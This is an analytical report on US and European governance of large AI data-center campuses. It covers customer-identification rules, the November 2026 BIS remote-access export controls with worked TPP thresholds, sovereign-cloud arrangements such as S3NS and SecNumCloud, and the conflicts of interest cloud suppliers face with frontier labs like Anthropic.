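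Industry's opposition was broader. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that the proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm a wide range of companies, internet users' privacy and ultimately national security. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but argued that the proposed methods would be ineffective. Some commenters had similarly said in 2021 that capable attackers would get around identity checks. That objection is serious when an attacker needs one cheap server for a week and can use a stolen credit card, but it is hard to imagine anyone renting several hundred megawatts that way. A foreign lab would be more likely to hide its ownership behind an American company, so the vague wording on beneficial owners matters more for a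 campus than the quality of the identity check.

Cost is also a minor issue for campuses. Commerce estimated that the rule would cost the whole industry between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The range is wide because Commerce didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. The larger group is mostly telecommunications resellers that may not sell IaaS. Even the high estimate works out at about $93,000 per company a year. Verifying a new account would take a manager around 20 minutes, at a cost of $39. Verifying a complicated foreign ownership structure would take far longer, but the cost would still be tiny compared with the value of the contract.

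The complaint that the AI reporting requirement is vague is better founded. The proposal covers models with "technical parameters of concern" that could aid cyberattacks, including by spreading disinformation, and leaves the exact technical conditions for Commerce to publish later. CDT thought this could cover many models. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the customer identification requirement despite its limitations. But they urged Commerce to hold back the AI provisions until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules, and to state more clearly what it wanted from them. If the US acts alone, a foreign lab could rent from a provider in another country.

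A numerical threshold would remove much of the vagueness for campuses. A site like Abilene could pass Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10^26 operations within days, so a provider renting such a site to a foreign developer would have to assume from the day it signed that the deal "could result" in a covered model. Commerce would then learn little from the provider's report about which models the developer later trained, unless it used its power under the proposal to request follow-up information, which the provider would have to supply within 15 days.

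### Covered by the definition, but with little to do

The proposal would cover Oracle and Amazon as providers and their dedicated clusters as products. But it would produce no identity file or training report for the two labs that use Abilene and Project Rainier. Commerce could inspect only whatever records the provider kept to show that the customer was American.

The government would still learn something about the providers. Every US provider would have to write an identification program, apparently even one whose only customer was an American lab. Each year, the provider would also have to certify to Commerce how many IaaS customers it had, who its foreign resellers were and what tools it used to detect the training of a covered model. A description of those tools would be useful to a regulator because so little is public about what cloud companies can recognize on their own machines,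 though it wouldn't cover any particular training run.

Widening the definition of IaaS to include landlords and chip-leasing vehicles would close the gap for a foreign lab that brings its own hardware, but American labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic would remain exempt. Commerce couldn't easily remove that exemption, because the 2021 order authorizes identity checks on foreign persons and has no provision for verifying American ones. A duty to report on a US lab's use of a US campus would probably need a new law, or at least a different legal basis.

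## How do the November 2026 US export rules treat dedicated capacity?

An American lab can usually rent a whole campus abroad without a US export license, but a company with a Chinese parent needs one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the main rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on November 19, 2026. It took effect that day, although BIS is accepting comments until January 2027. The rule very probably doesn't cover campuses in the United States, even if the user is foreign.

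The 2024 identification proposal would have imposed obligations on companies that sell cloud services. The 2026 rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which control goods, software and technology. BIS therefore regulates the chips, and the license depends on who will use them.

### What triggers the license

Under the new section 744.24, anyone who exports advanced AI chips or servers, ships them between foreign countries, or transfers them within one needs a license if they know the hardware will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP) to or for restricted companies. A restricted company has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including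 China, Russia and Iran.

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, so BIS uses whichever length gives the highest result. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. For the H100:

- 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

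Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed and halves the bit length, so the result is the same. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s.

A campus of a million H100-equivalents has about 15.8 billion TPP, roughly 1,300 times the threshold. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At Abilene, that would be about 300 of the site's GB200 chips, drawing around 0.6 megawatts of the site's 824. At 40% utilization, those chips would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations specified in the revoked 2023 executive order. A restricted company that took a whole campus would pass the threshold with the first few racks, so whether the rules applied would depend only on the company's identity.

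Only the capacity that restricted companies get counts toward the 12 million TPP threshold. A million chips reserved for an American lab would normally count as zero. TPP measures speed, not total computation, so on a literal reading a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s exceeds the threshold whether it rents them for a week or for five years.

### Linked sites and the customer's customers

A company can't stay under the limit by splitting its capacity between sites that work together, because BIS counts "linked data centers" as one. These are facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Two foreign sites connected like Fairwater's in Wisconsin and Atlanta would clearly count as linked.

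Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that BIS doesn't clearly say whether to add together the capacity rented by separate restricted customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 500 H100s at one site, neither would exceed the threshold alone, but together they would. It is also unclear how the rules treat a customer that links sites itself. A restricted company could use software like Anthropic's orchestration layer to combine capacity from several cloud companies, possibly without any of them knowing the total.

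The words "to or for" extend the control beyond the direct customer. In its introduction to the rule, BIS says they cover a customer outside the restricted countries that trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in the training, or provides models to such a company. BIS refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" and calls these "SI" models.

That last category could affect an American lab's foreign campus. For example, the lab might sell access to a finished model to one Chinese-owned business. The campus needs a license if all the capacity behind the service counts, but probably doesn't if only the share that serves that business counts. Under the second reading, somebody has to measure that share. The published excerpts don't make clear which reading is right. A cloud company that rents bare metal to the lab can't see who is using the model, so it would have to rely on the lab to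 tell it.

### An older control on exclusive users

Single-tenant campuses also come under paragraph (a)(3) of section 744.23, which dates from November 2023. It requires a license for advanced chips that are "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement covers subsidiaries operating outside those countries.

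In November BIS went further. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS said that chips are "for" a restricted company if the company buys them, even indirectly, or is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data center's computing capacity, where primary means more than 50% of the total. BIS said this had always been the meaning and told companies in violation to report themselves.

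For a campus with one restricted user, this older control may be stricter than the new one. BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, but Katten says direct sales to restricted companies generally face a presumption of denial. If BIS treats an exclusive remote user like a direct buyer, a Chinese-owned company would have a better chance of getting access to 40% of a large campus than to all of a small one.

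### Does the type of contract matter?

The type of contract affects who needs the license more than whether anyone does.

Selling computing time is the clearest case of providing access. The published descriptions don't distinguish bare metal from managed services, so an operator couldn't avoid the export control by giving the customer the administrator passwords.

With an equipment lease, the lessor hands over the hardware itself. If an SPV shipped racks abroad for a restricted company to use, the older control would apply whether or not a lease counts as "access". If the racks were already abroad, leasing them to a new company would change the end user, which US export law treats as a separate transfer. The SPV could need a license in either case, though it would probably have had no duties under the 2024 proposal.

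A landlord that leases only a building supplies no computing and probably doesn't provide access, but a restricted tenant's chips still need a license to be shipped there. Landlords and lenders could also be liable under a separate provision, General Prohibition Ten, which bars anyone from storing, financing or servicing controlled items while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

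### Who has to check and apply?

The chip supplier must first obtain information about the foreign data center's customer checks, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A supplier that ships without a license must also warn the recipient in writing that a later change of use could require one.

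This could be difficult on a campus with several companies. BIS expects the information to come from "the foreign data center", but a landlord may know only the cloud company that signed its lease. The supplier would then need to get the information from whichever company deals with the final user.

Duties continue after delivery because BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country. Legal commentaries differ on who is responsible. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is the person possessing the equipment. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it is anyone who possesses the equipment or is responsible for it, and National Law Review says it is the owner, operator or other party making the transfer. At a foreign campus set up like Abilene, Oracle would fit all three descriptions. A chip-leasing SPV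 would fit National Law Review's because it holds title to the chips, but would fit Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's only if it kept legal possession during the lease.

Katten advises data-center companies to write audit, suspension and termination rights into their contracts. Operators of foreign campuses who follow this advice may get clearer rights to cut off a tenant than any in the published terms for Anthropic's US capacity.

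### Are domestic US campuses outside the rule?

Some legal summaries can give the impression that section 744.24 covers American sites. Katten and the National Law Review write that it applies to data centers "anywhere in the world", while WilmerHale says it covers shipments "to any foreign country".

WilmerHale's narrower description fits the regulations better. An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. Installing servers in Abilene or changing who uses them there is none of these. The requirement to collect customer information also refers to a "foreign data center".

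So a Chinese-owned company could apparently rent a cluster in Texas without anyone needing a license under section 744.24, though separate rules on weapons and military-intelligence work might still prevent it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes a BIS warning that training a model for such a company is a red flag for those uses, wherever the cloud provider is located. It is unclear whether the Texas site's capacity would count toward the threshold of a foreign site linked to it.

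The firms also disagree about which users count as restricted. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies merely located in a restricted country, or owned or controlled from one. The other firms say the license requirement applies only if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one, which matches the language they quote. Jones Day may have merged this test with the wider ownership question that suppliers have to ask. For example, a supplier to a Singapore company with a large Chinese minority investor has to look into the investor, but the investment alone probably doesn't make the company restricted.

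### The exception for US-headquartered companies

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion high there. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. The other firms list only the first five countries, possibly because the US already required licenses for most of the Middle East.

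In the five countries, no license is necessary under this part of the rule if the ultimate consignee or end user has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States. The exporter must instead report to BIS by the first business day of the following month. Each report covers:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
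- the product, its export classification, its TPP and the quantity;
- the date of the transaction.

If a US cloud company runs the campus, the exception clearly applies. If a Malaysian cloud company receives the chips and rents them all to an American lab, the answer depends on whether a remote customer counts as an end user. The export regulations generally define an end user as the person abroad who receives and uses the item, which doesn't fit a lab that logs in from California.

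The exception doesn't apply to section 744.24, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a license to give a restricted company more than 12 million TPP.

### Two foreign campuses

Suppose developers build one campus for an American lab that provides nothing to restricted companies, and another for a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. The table shows how the rules would treat each campus in Norway, which has no special license requirement, and in Malaysia.

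| Contract | American lab in Norway | American lab in Malaysia | Company with a Chinese parent in Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building lease, tenant brings chips | No license | No license, but monthly reports | License for the tenant's chips |
| Chip lease from an SPV | No license | Probably no license, but monthly reports | License for the leased chips |
| Computing time from a US cloud company | No license | No license, but monthly reports | License for the cloud company's chips |
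| Computing time from a local cloud company | No license | Unclear whether the lab is the end user | License for the cloud company's chips |

For the American lab, compliance is mostly paperwork. The supplier still has to ask about the data center's customers, but a single-tenant campus has only one. But US policy could become less favorable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the president has talked about restricting data centers that American companies operate abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

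The license requirement would still apply if the Chinese-owned company moved the contract to a subsidiary or an outside cloud company. Computing that the company uses only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content to users, may be exempt. The supplier would have to report the company's name, the TPP and its own checks to BIS. The exception excludes any system that generates new content, so the company couldn't also train a chatbot on the same capacity. Katten warns that BIS contradicts itself, because the rule's introduction says that data centers serving recommender systems need a license after 90 days.

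If the Chinese-owned company's campus were already running, the data center would have to obtain a license, not just apply for one, by February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions. This deadline covers data centers that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power, a phrase BIS doesn't define. Shipments already on their way get a separate 30-day grace period.

### What the repeal removed

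The November rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Biden administration published the rule in January 2025, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce it. The rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and limits on how much computing power many other countries could import. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

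The old rule was more generous to small buyers. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a low-volume exception allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. But that limit counted chips shipped to each recipient, while the new one counts computing power provided to restricted companies.

It was also more explicit about campuses that several companies run. Its program for approving data centers allowed for different companies to own the building, guard it, own the chips, handle computer security and use the machines. The chip owner applied and had to name the other companies if it couldn't certify everything itself, according to the US Census Bureau's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*. BIS has kept a general program for approved end users but abolished this one, through which it would have learned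 who did what at each site.

### Can BIS control computing as a service?

BIS used to say it couldn't regulate the rental of computing power itself. Its guidance, which the consultancy TIMEWELL dates to 2009, was that providing "computational capacity" wasn't subject to the export regulations, because the provider didn't send the user any goods, software or technology. On that view, a cloud company didn't need to ask a customer's nationality.

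BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but it hasn't become law. TIMEWELL reports that the bill has now stalled in the Senate twice, and that it would create a new category called "remote access" instead of changing the definition of an export. Since items in the United States are generally subject to the export regulations, the bill could apparently apply to a foreign company that rents an American campus. Section 744.24 very probably doesn't cover such a company.

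WilmerHale argues that BIS's support for the bill implies that BIS thought it needed new authority. BIS calls the November rule a "logical extension" of existing controls. The agency's case is strongest for new shipments, because it has long made licenses depend on how the buyer will use an item. Its case is also reasonable when a data center takes on a new restricted customer, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user.

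BIS's case for requiring a license is weakest when a data center keeps serving the same restricted customer on the same chips, because the chips don't move and their use doesn't change. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition a license would lift here. Even if BIS couldn't penalize the existing service, the threat of future export restrictions could be effective, because a campus cut off from American chips would have trouble replacing its hardware.

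## What do dedicated regions, on-premises cloud and sovereign cloud show?

Governments and large companies were renting dedicated clouds before AI labs began using whole campuses. Some had the provider install its machines in their building. Others chose a local company that runs the provider's technology, or a cloud with no connection to the provider. These products are designed to separate ownership, operation and use, and their makers publish much more about who does what than Oracle or Amazon do about Abilene or New Carlisle.

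Dedicated regions, on-premises cloud and sovereign cloud have one large drawback as precedents for the customer-verification proposals. Their buyers wanted protection from the provider, or from a government that could give the provider orders, while the proposals need a provider that can monitor its customer.

### The provider's machines in the customer's building

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells racks called Outposts that stand in the customer's data center. AWS runs the service and the customer secures the room, as AWS's *The Shared Responsibility Model* sets out. Each rack has a removable device, the Nitro Security Key, and AWS says nobody can decrypt the data on the rack without it. By removing the key, a customer can make the data unreadable to everyone, including AWS, but the customer can't run the service without AWS.

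In December 2025, AWS extended this to large AI clusters by launching AI Factories (AWS, 2025). The customer provides space and power in a building it owns or leases, and AWS installs Trainium or Nvidia chips there in about three to six months. AWS says only its staff may operate the equipment, but the customer decides which accounts can use it and can keep its encryption keys outside AWS. AWS will also discuss nationality or security-clearance rules for local staff.

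Oracle's equivalent, Dedicated Region, puts a full Oracle cloud region in a data center the customer chooses. Oracle installs, patches and monitors it around the clock, according to Oracle's *Dedicated Region Overview*. The customer supplies the power, cooling and guards, and Oracle's staff work inside a caged area that holds Oracle's equipment. The customer can put its own firewall between the region and the internet. But under the design rules in Oracle's *Dedicated Region Security*, the firewall can't block Oracle's management traffic, and the customer has 72 hours to update it when Oracle changes the list of allowed addresses.

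So a customer can have a cloud to itself, in its own building, while the provider controls the machines. Oracle's delivery policies class the services it installs at customers' sites as "Public Cloud Services". A Dedicated Region partly answers the objection in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a provider's records don't cover computers a company runs on its own premises, because Oracle runs the computers at the customer's site and has the records. A lab that leases racks and operates them itself, as Anthropic might under Anthropic Direct, has no provider running the computers and holding those records.

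### Partners that run someone else's cloud

With Oracle Alloy, another company sells Oracle's cloud under its own brand. Oracle names NRI in Japan and Saudi Telecom Company as operators. Oracle has given conflicting descriptions of who runs the machines. Oracle (2022) announced that partners could run Alloy with "full control of operations", and an Oracle executive quoted in Channel Futures' *Oracle Cloud’s New Alloy Platform* said partners would call Oracle only about significant problems. Oracle's current documentation describes an "Oracle-managed cloud foundation", with the partner handling prices, accounts and support.

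The documentation is probably the better guide to how Alloy works now, because partners use it to plan their sites, though contracts may differ. If so, the partner would have the customer files and Oracle would have most of the machine records. A regulator that required only the partner to verify customers would leave out Oracle, the company best placed to report what those customers' machines were doing.

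S3NS, a French company that runs Google's cloud technology, has a cleaner split. The defense and technology group Thales controls it, and only S3NS employees operate the service, in data centers in France, according to Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering*. Google writes the software but doesn't install it. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes what happens to each update:

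1. S3NS intercepts the update and sends it to a "quarantine" copy of the cloud that has no customer data.
2. Automated tools take the program files apart and check them against security criteria.
3. S3NS compares the new version's behavior with the old one's.
4. S3NS decides whether to install it in the cloud that customers use.

S3NS also has access to Google's source code. These are much stronger checks on a technology supplier than anything published about the AI campuses. But S3NS updates about five million components a year, or nearly 14,000 a day, with a staff of about 200. People can read only a tiny fraction of that, so the process is probably better at catching crude tampering than a carefully hidden flaw.

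Bleu, which Capgemini and Orange own equally, plans to do the same with Microsoft's Azure and Microsoft 365. In September 2026 it was still seeking the French government's SecNumCloud certification, which S3NS received in December 2025, according to ChannelNews' *Bleu obtient les certifications ISO 27001 et HDS*.

In the table below, entries marked "inferred" follow from how the service works. The others come from the companies' own descriptions.

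| | AWS AI Factory | Oracle Dedicated Region | S3NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches the software | AWS | Oracle | S3NS, after testing Google's updates |
| Holds the encryption keys | Customer, if it uses an external key store | Oracle's key service, under the customer's settings (inferred) | S3NS has access during processing (inferred) |
| Controls who enters | Customer | Customer at the building, Oracle in its caged area | S3NS |
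| Receives usage data | AWS (inferred) | Oracle | S3NS |
| Can suspend service | AWS (inferred) | Oracle (inferred) | S3NS (inferred) |

Customers of AI Factories and Dedicated Region can also shut everything down by cutting the power, which OpenAI cannot do at Abilene, where Crusoe runs the buildings.

Google's power over S3NS takes much longer to have an effect. S3NS could keep its service running for six to 12 months without Google's updates, according to LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance ou « d'obéissance » ?*. Google may also know little about how much S3NS's customers use. Google Cloud says that the partner handles billing in its partner-operated clouds and that consumption doesn't appear in Google's console. Google could still receive totals some other way, for example to calculate its fee.

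### Clouds with no connection to the provider

Google also sells an air-gapped version of its Distributed Cloud, which never has to connect to Google or the public internet. Google, a partner or the customer can operate it, and the operator has to bring in each software update. If the customer operates it, Google gets no live usage data and can't suspend the service remotely. Google can only stop supplying updates and support.

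A provider can still operate a cloud that is disconnected from the internet. Amazon has run classified regions for US intelligence agencies since 2014, using its own employees with security clearances. They can see how the machines are running, although secrecy rules limit whom they can tell.

An air-gapped site that the customer runs has no outside witness of this kind. Even a government that wants distance from its suppliers may need one. Vincent Strubel heads ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency that issues the SecNumCloud certification. He told a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 that the agency depends on the provider when it handles an incident in a cloud (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). A ministry with state secrets may accept having no such witness. But if a frontier lab ran its own disconnected campus, a regulator would have to rely on the lab's account of its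 training runs or find another source, such as electricity meter readings.

### "Possession, custody, or control"

European governments wanted local operators largely because of the CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018 after Microsoft fought a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. When US authorities make a valid legal demand, a communications or computing provider under US jurisdiction has to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored.

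Possession and custody usually mean that the company holds the data. Control is harder to define. US courts have long used the same phrase in disputes over evidence, but some require a legal right to obtain the material, while others accept a practical ability to get it. Two companies can therefore both be answerable for the same data. Owning the building doesn't make a company answerable, because a landlord isn't a communications or computing provider.

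If a French ministry had an AWS AI Factory in its own data center, AWS would have to hand over the ministry's billing and usage records if a US court ordered it to. It is less clear whether AWS would have to hand over the ministry's files. AWS's Nitro system is designed to keep AWS staff out of the servers, and the ministry could keep its encryption keys elsewhere, so AWS could argue that it has only encrypted data it can't read.

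Strubel rejects encryption as a defense. He argues that a cloud provider must eventually get access to the key to process the data. The Nitro design weakens his argument, because a key can reach the server without any employee being able to see it. But AWS writes Nitro's software, and a court that accepted practical ability might ask whether AWS could change it.

Strubel says that Google is subject to US law but couldn't comply with a CLOUD Act order to produce S3NS's data, because it has no access to the data. A French member of parliament argued in a written question published by the Assemblée nationale that the act would apply to S3NS if Google had de facto control of the company. Thales has described S3NS both as a joint venture with Google and as entirely under Thales's control. Public information about the company's operations supports the second description, since S3NS runs the machines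 and decides which updates to install.

Sylvain Rutten, a consultant quoted by LeMagIT, objects more broadly that US law applies wherever there is a technological dependency, so French data centers and French capital don't make a cloud trustworthy. He is right that Google has leverage over S3NS, because it can stop sending updates. But that power doesn't let Google read customer files, and the CLOUD Act is about access to data.

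### How SecNumCloud picks out one provider

Under SecNumCloud, ANSSI decides who the provider is in advance. The current version of the requirements, in ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), mainly added criteria for protection against non-European law. The provider has to meet two main conditions:

- Ownership: its headquarters and capital have to be European.
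- Operation: it has to be able to run the service autonomously, even if another company designed the technology.

Non-European suppliers and subcontractors are allowed if they have no access to customers' data. Strubel considers the ownership rules the only known way to deal with the risk from foreign law. AWS would therefore fail these rules in the ministry example above, even if the ministry owned the building and held every key.

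ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d’un service* (2025), which approved S3NS for three years, names Thales Cloud Sécurisé as the only provider and doesn't mention Google. If the service falls short of the requirements, Thales Cloud Sécurisé has to answer to ANSSI, even though the technology came from Google.

The certificate doesn't pass from one layer to the next. NumSpot, a French cloud company, uses infrastructure from Outscale, which was already certified. NumSpot still had to go through the process itself, according to LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud : NumSpot valide le jalon J1 pour cinq services PaaS*. Alliancy's *Numspot qualifie son IaaS, OVHcloud ajoute une troisième offre* reported that it qualified in September 2026. Under a similar rule at Abilene, Oracle would be responsible for the cloud service and couldn't rely on a certificate that Crusoe had earned for the buildings.

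SecNumCloud also covers services that reserve machines for one customer. Orange Business obtained the certification for a cloud with physically separate resources for each customer, including processors for training AI models, according to ChannelNews' *Orange Business obtient une seconde qualification SecNumCloud pour Cloud Avenue*. The 2024 US proposal would likewise have treated dedicated servers as IaaS.

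The SecNumCloud label has been mandatory for hosting the French state's sensitive data since August 22, 2026, and about 15 providers have it, according to Clubic's *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal*. Qualifying can be slow, and it took the company Free Pro nearly 35 months.

The certification covers how securely the provider runs the service. It doesn't make S3NS responsible for finding out whether a customer is training a dangerous model. S3NS isn't always independent of its users either, because its parent company, Thales, runs internal systems and engineering work on its cloud. In that case, S3NS has the same conflict of interest as a lab with in-house compute.

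### Ministries and frontier labs

Most sovereign-cloud contracts are tiny compared with the cost of an AI campus. France's central purchasing body bought €84 million of cloud services in 2025, including €22 million of SecNumCloud-certified services from European providers, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. EU institutions can spend up to €180 million over six years under the contract described in the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026). Anthropic's compute spending in the second quarter of 2026 averaged more than €180 million every four days.

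The hardware also differs in scale. A Dedicated Region starts with three racks and can grow to more than 450, according to Oracle's *OCI Dedicated Region FAQ*. If each of 450 racks held 72 Nvidia processors, as a GB200 rack typically does, the region would have about 32,000, or 8% of Abilene's expected total. The division of duties could stay the same on a larger site, but mistakes would cost more. S3NS can hold back an update while it runs tests, but on a campus with hundreds of thousands of chips, delaying an urgent repair could leave a lot of expensive equipment idle.

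France got strong terms from Google despite buying little, probably because SecNumCloud controls access to a market that Google wanted to enter. A frontier lab's bargaining power comes from its spending, but the lab has less of it when it urgently needs more chips and few suppliers can deliver them. The lab may also prefer to use its leverage to negotiate price, delivery dates and chip design.

Even a lab in a strong bargaining position would probably ask for the protections a ministry wants, such as encryption keys held outside the provider's cloud and no access to its servers for the provider's staff, but it has little reason to ask for an independent operator that answers to a regulator. The French government created that role by requiring certification to host sensitive state data.

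## What does customer verification add when the tenant is a known frontier lab?

Checking the identity of OpenAI or Anthropic adds very little, because their cloud suppliers already know who they are. Proposals for customer verification also include other duties, such as checking what a lab reports about its training runs, and some of those could still be useful. It is less clear that suppliers would carry out these duties when the customer pays them billions of dollars and they may own part of it.

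### The case that verification is redundant

A skeptic could argue:

1. Customer verification exists to reveal customers whom the provider or the government doesn't know.
2. A lab that takes a gigawatt campus negotiates with its suppliers for months, and the press names it.
3. The provider and the government therefore already know the customer, so checking its identity reveals nothing.

Egan and Heim proposed customer verification partly to reveal unknown customers. They also wanted it to show whether leading AI companies, which were already well known, were keeping the voluntary safety commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. Identity checks are only one of the duties that Heim and colleagues proposed for providers.

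The tenant of a single-tenant campus isn't always publicly known. OpenAI is known to be the tenant at Abilene and Anthropic at New Carlisle, but QTS wouldn't name Microsoft as its tenant near Atlanta. A site's user can also change quickly. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, agreed to give Anthropic the entire capacity of xAI's Colossus 1 within the month, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia processors, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX announced the deal, but a company less interested in publicity might not have.

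Verifying a known lab's name still adds little. Amazon, for example, has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, so it already knows who the company is.

### What an identity check could still find

Control of a lab can change after it signs a contract, and the largest investors may not be the people in charge. At Anthropic, the founders collectively hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to the newsletter thezvi, while Google and Amazon get shares without votes. The founders' share will eventually expire. A provider that rechecked its customer's ownership and control as part of ordinary identity verification would notice such a change. But Anthropic had to publish these arrangements to sell shares to the public, so the government would learn little from the provider's file on it and more from a file on a private company.

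Verifying a lab doesn't identify its affiliates or foreign users, who would need identity checks of their own. For a finished model, the cloud company may know these users better than the lab does, because businesses can buy Claude through their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts, and the cloud company bills them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue came this way in the first half of 2026. A regulator that wanted to know which foreign companies were paying for Claude would probably have to ask both the cloud companies and Anthropic.

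Sub-letting is the best reason to keep identity checks. Suppose OpenAI rented 1% of the finished Abilene campus to another developer. By Epoch AI's estimate for the whole site, that developer would get about 10,000 H100-equivalents, around 13 times the threshold in the November 2026 export rule. At 40% utilization, the developer could also reach the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations in less than ten months.

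Oracle might not notice if OpenAI sublet capacity to another developer. If Oracle rents OpenAI bare metal, the other developer's work would run on servers that Oracle already lists as OpenAI's. Checking OpenAI at the start of the contract wouldn't reveal the new user. Catching this would require OpenAI to tell Oracle about any company to which it sublet a large amount of capacity, and someone to verify that company as if it were a new customer.

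Frontier labs have little reason to sublet while they are short of compute. That could change if demand fell, because renting out idle machines would help a lab cover its minimum payments.

### Duties that go beyond identity

Workload reporting, which would provide a second source of information on the lab's training runs, would probably be more useful than verifying the lab's identity. The 2023 executive order required developers to report the computing used in their largest training runs, their security measures and their safety-test results, but Heim and colleagues note that it didn't specify how anyone would verify those reports. They suggest checking them against the provider's records. If a lab said it had trained several small models and not one large one, the provider could check whether the pattern of use was consistent with that. The provider might report to the government only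 when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Before supplying the compute for a run above the reporting threshold, it could also ask for proof that the lab had notified the government.

These checks are useful even for a known lab, because its reports can still be wrong. They work best for verifying the amount of computing. If a lab divided a training run between several suppliers, someone would need to add up the suppliers' records.

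Warning about unusual use is a form of incident notification. The provider could tell the lab that its servers were trying to make forbidden connections, or tell a regulator if the lab didn't respond. To do this, the provider would need to know what use was normal for the lab, but nothing new about the lab's identity.

Refusing or suspending service is a form of enforcement, but a provider often can't single out one model or job. Suspending service over one experiment could also cut off users the lab serves from the same machines, which would make the provider reluctant to act on weak evidence.

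### Would a supplier act against its largest customer?

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that these relationships could create conflicts of interest. The table uses the filing's figures as Hindustan Times reported them. The effects in the last column are inferences.

| Role | Size of the interest | Likely effect on the supplier |
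|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Minimum-spend contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Avoids an interruption that could cost it payments |
| Investor | About $18 billion from Amazon and $23 billion from Google, with up to $35 billion more committed | Avoids reports that would reduce Anthropic's value |
| Distributor | 48% of Anthropic's revenue passes through the three companies' marketplaces, and they keep a fee | Loses fees if Claude becomes unavailable |
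| Rival | All three build or sell competing models | Gains if Anthropic has to stop or slow down |

A regulator would worry that these suppliers are too loyal to Anthropic, but Anthropic told investors that the suppliers' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA's report on the earlier draft of its filing. In the final filing, Anthropic warns that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and could favor their own models. A supplier might therefore keep quiet to protect its investment, or make an unjustified report to hurt a competitor.

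Under a take-or-pay contract, Amazon has less to lose from reporting a violation by Anthropic than from suspending service. If Amazon reported the violation and the government ordered Anthropic to stop a training run, Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments. But if Amazon disconnected the machines itself, it would no longer be delivering the capacity Anthropic had agreed to buy, and could lose payments or breach the contract.

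This protection works only if the lab can pay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2026 that overestimating the company's growth by one year could bankrupt it. A long shutdown could also bankrupt it, and a supplier would know this when deciding whether to report something.

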